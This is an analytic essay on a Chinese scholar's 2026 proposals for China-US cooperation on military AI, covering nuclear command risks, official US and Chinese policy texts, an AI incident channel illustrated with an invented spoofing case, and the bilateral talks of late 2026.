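China and the United States have since agreed that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with a former State Department arms control specialist. The agreement does not settle how far AI may be used in early warning or in advising the people who make that decision, the areas where Qi expected human control to weaken.

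## The 2026 essay on competition and cooperation in military AI

Qi returned to human control in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (2026), an essay that China-US Focus published on 12 June. He argues that China and the United States will keep competing over military AI but should still cooperate to limit its dangers, a mixture he calls "coopetition". The essay also appeared that month in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, a collection from the Tsinghua center that runs AI talks with Brookings. The collection lists Qi as deputy head of his department at Peking University.

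### Three levels of military use

Qi sorts military AI by the level of command it affects. At the tactical level, it helps soldiers and weapons act faster and more accurately. For example, software might spot a missile truck in a drone's video and pass its position to an artillery unit within seconds. Qi thinks the two countries compete most directly at this level. Each use has a limited effect, though he warns that it can spill over.

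At the theatre level, one commander directs ships, aircraft and ground forces across a region. AI can combine intelligence from many sources and suggest which forces should respond. Suppose it links a jammed radar, a ship changing course and a missile unit leaving its base, and recommends striking the unit. A commander with only a few minutes to decide might accept because the picture looks complete, which would turn an isolated incident into a battle. Qi worries that a fast battlefield could escape commanders' control or "seduce" them in this way.

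At the strategic level, which concerns nuclear weapons, Qi mostly repeats his 2021 argument that AI could expose the weaker side's missiles. He also worries that leaders may rely too heavily on AI advice. For instance, a deepfake of a general ordering a launch could mislead both the software and the people reading its report.

### More than a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, two states that only want to be safe still end up in an arms race. Qi thinks the contest over military AI is worse. He writes that both countries hope the technology will change the status quo in their favour, rather than merely preserve it.

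A variation on the earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why motives matter. Each state gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both build a new weapon and 0 if it alone holds back. For a state that only wants safety, building alone might be worth 2, since it pays for a weapon it didn't need. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from building. Holding back is at least as good as building when p is 0.5 or more, so enough reassurance can end the race.

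For a state that wants an advantage, building alone might be worth 5. The expected value of building is then 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is more than the 3p it would get from not building, however much it trusts its rival. Only fear of what the rival might do later could stop it from building.

Qi offers little evidence about either government's motives, but he describes both in the same terms, which is more even-handed than the official Chinese line. According to Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Beijing blames the unilateralism of specific countries, not the technologies themselves, for making the threats worse.

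If Qi is right about motives, talks probably can't end the race. He accepts that recognising shared risks won't be enough to stop the spiral of suspicion. His proposals make more sense as ways to avoid an accidental war while the race continues.

### AI throughout the nuclear system

Qi thinks the strategic problem is bigger than "controlling the button" because AI is embedded at many points in systems that combine people and machines. The two countries therefore have to manage whole systems, not just a few tools. Before a president decides, software may have chosen where to point satellites, filtered their data, identified a flash as a missile, estimated its target and ranked the possible responses. If each of these five steps were right 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 5% of reports would contain at least one error. People would catch some of these errors, but only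 if they checked the earlier steps as well as the final screen.

In 2021 Qi doubted that a human in the loop was enough. In the 2026 essay he adds that leaders may depend on people or organisations that use AI, so a general who never uses the software could still pass on its mistakes.

Qi doesn't say which uses are too dangerous to allow. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, takes the idea further in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic. He suggests breaking nuclear systems and possible conflicts into steps, identifying the risks at each one, and looking for red lines that both countries could accept.

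### What the official texts say

Qi cites official documents to show that both countries already accept some restraint. He describes the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 accurately. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the directive is looser than Qi's summary might suggest. It sets no fixed level of judgment, doesn't require a human in the loop, and exempts some supervised defensive systems from the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

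His account of the US Political Declaration on military AI is also fair, although he doesn't mention that it isn't legally binding. The February 2023 version called for human control over the steps that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. The final version, released that November, omits this passage, which came close to Qi's concern about embedded AI.

In its December 2021 position paper, China asks major powers to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly, as Qi reports. It also asks states not to seek absolute military advantage, which is in slight tension with his claim that both countries want to gain an edge.

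Qi is less convincing when he calls China's approach "somewhat more explicitly regulatory" than the American one. That description is reasonable if he means that China wants the United Nations to negotiate rules. But the directive binds the Pentagon's weapons programmes, while the Chinese documents he cites are diplomatic statements. He names no equivalent rule for the Chinese armed forces.

In both versions of the essay, Qi also misdates Xi and Biden's statement on human control of nuclear weapons. He places it at a summit in December 2024, but the two leaders met in Lima on 16 November, and Sun gives the right month in the same collection. The wrong date doesn't affect Qi's argument. His wording matters more, because he writes that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons, whereas the White House account referred more narrowly to the decision to use them.

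### Rules and unofficial research

Qi makes three proposals: official communication channels, work on rules in multilateral bodies, and Track II research that reaches decision-makers.

Qi would accept a very modest start on rules at the United Nations or among the five permanent members of its Security Council. China and the United States could jointly support the principle that armed forces should use AI weapons only under certain conditions and in certain ways, even without a test for applying it. The principle would not forbid anything specific, but even agreeing on that looks difficult. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump opposed global AI rules again in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump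 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A statement by the five nuclear powers might be easier, since it wouldn't need a new body.

Qi wants Track II work to include joint research by scholars and think tanks, with fewer bureaucratic barriers between their findings and military decisions. He says that Track II dialogues have already had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. Jiang, by contrast, cites a 2021 joint report by a Shanghai institute and the Carnegie Endowment on cyberattacks and nuclear command systems, whose points did not enter policy between the two countries.

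### The incident channel

Qi's most useful proposal is a channel for AI-related accidents and anomalies. He models it on the Cold War hotline but gives it a narrower purpose. Officials would use it only to establish whether an anomaly was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not to solve the crisis or settle who was to blame.

He doesn't define these words, but they suggest fairly clear questions. Did anything happen, or did a sensor get it wrong? Is the problem confined to one place? Is a system working badly? Has someone fed it false signals? Are other systems starting to fail?

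Here is an invented case. At 02:10, six Chinese uncrewed patrol boats turn towards an American destroyer 12 nautical miles away, at 30 knots. Software on the destroyer labels this a coordinated attack. In fact, false satellite-navigation signals have confused the boats. A Chinese officer sends a message at 02:16, using the five items that Qi lists for exchange:

| Item | Message | What it reveals | Reason to hide or distort it |
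|---|---|---|---|
| Time window | "Began at 02:07. We expect control by 02:26." | How quickly operators notice a fault | A slow response looks incompetent |
| Affected sector | "Navigation on one type of unarmed boat." | Which equipment has the weakness | Armed boats may use the same software |
| Confidence in attribution | "Low. Possibly outside interference." | How well China can trace an attack | Blaming an outsider is less embarrassing |
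| Signs of spoofing | "Satellite and onboard positions disagree." | How China detects false signals | An enemy could learn to avoid detection |
| Containment | "We have sent a stop command to all six." | That a remote stop exists | An enemy could try to block or copy it |

The boats need 24 minutes to reach the destroyer, so the captain has 18 minutes after the message to turn away, warn the boats and watch them. A fast cruise missile would cover the same distance in under two minutes, too little time for any exchange of messages. Qi's channel is therefore better suited to slow incidents, or to preventing a second clash after the first.

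The Americans would have to reveal things too. A question about the boats might show how well the destroyer can track them. If an American unit had sent the false signals, the US government would have to admit it, lie or say nothing. Leaving blame out helps because the Chinese officer can report a fault without accepting responsibility for it. But Qi's list includes confidence in attribution, which partly means deciding who is to blame.

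The harder problem is that a country planning a real attack could send the same message to gain time. Suppose one such incident in ten is an attack, and that both attackers and innocent operators always report a malfunction. The captain then learns nothing from the message, and the chance of an attack is still 10%. Now suppose the boats stop by 02:26 in 90% of malfunctions but only 5% of attacks. If they stop, the chance of an attack falls to about 0.6%. If they keep coming, it rises to about 51%. A promise the other side can check is far more useful than an explanation, so containment may be the most valuable item on the list.

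Either government might also refuse to talk. China declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former officials argue that AI talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which Beijing may find less appealing. A fixed list of items could help, because each government could decide in peacetime what it was willing to share.

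### Official talks in late 2026

By late 2026, China and the United States had official talks on AI and official talks between their militaries, but they had not announced a separate forum for military AI.

The AI talks began in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao and colleagues note that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to launch a government dialogue. Officials held a first session in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

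This resembles Qi's proposal and came three months after his essay, but neither fact is evidence that he influenced it. The United States had itself proposed an alert system, and other scholars had asked for similar channels. The official version may also cover different incidents from Qi's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of warnings about serious incidents involving either country's advanced models, which could include a commercial model breaking into a foreign computer system. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert.

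The military talks might suit Qi's version better. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Naval officers then met in Shanghai to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), but neither account mentions AI.

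Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Bessent, who said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons, though even an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would count as "involved". Xi's reported remarks were about keeping AI in general under human control, and neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

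### How other analysts see it

Christopher LaRoche, writing for the American magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, shares Qi's fear that one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. EconoTimes reports that he thinks the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Qi's list would give them a common message format, but not criteria for when an officer should send a message.

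Qi disagrees more fundamentally with the Center for a New American Security over holding back China's military AI. An American planner who fears a Chinese edge has reason to restrict China and negotiate with it at the same time, but Qi would probably reply that each new restriction or deployment gives China another reason to catch up. An incident channel doesn't depend on settling this disagreement.

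Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University, is more specific than Qi about what the two countries should promise. He wants them to explore commitments not to attack each other's AI in nuclear command systems by hacking it or poisoning its data. He would also keep nuclear weapons off unmanned platforms, starting in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait. Both promises would be hard to verify, and Jiang admits that nuclear command networks may share parts with civilian ones. He also asks the two governments to compare what they mean by "human control", a term the Lima and Shenzhen announcements did not define.

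Jiang suggests investigating accidents involving unmanned equipment under procedures like those for international air crashes. These would complement Qi's channel, since investigators can take months to work out why six boats changed course, but a ship's captain needs to know within minutes whether the boats will stop.

Jiang also reports that some Chinese experts favour a no-first-use policy for nuclear weapons, because a state that will never fire first can use a simpler command system and take more time over its decisions. China already has such a policy and the United States does not. In the Tsinghua version of his essay, Qi writes that principles such as no first use are needed for stability, but this sentence does not appear in the China-US Focus version.
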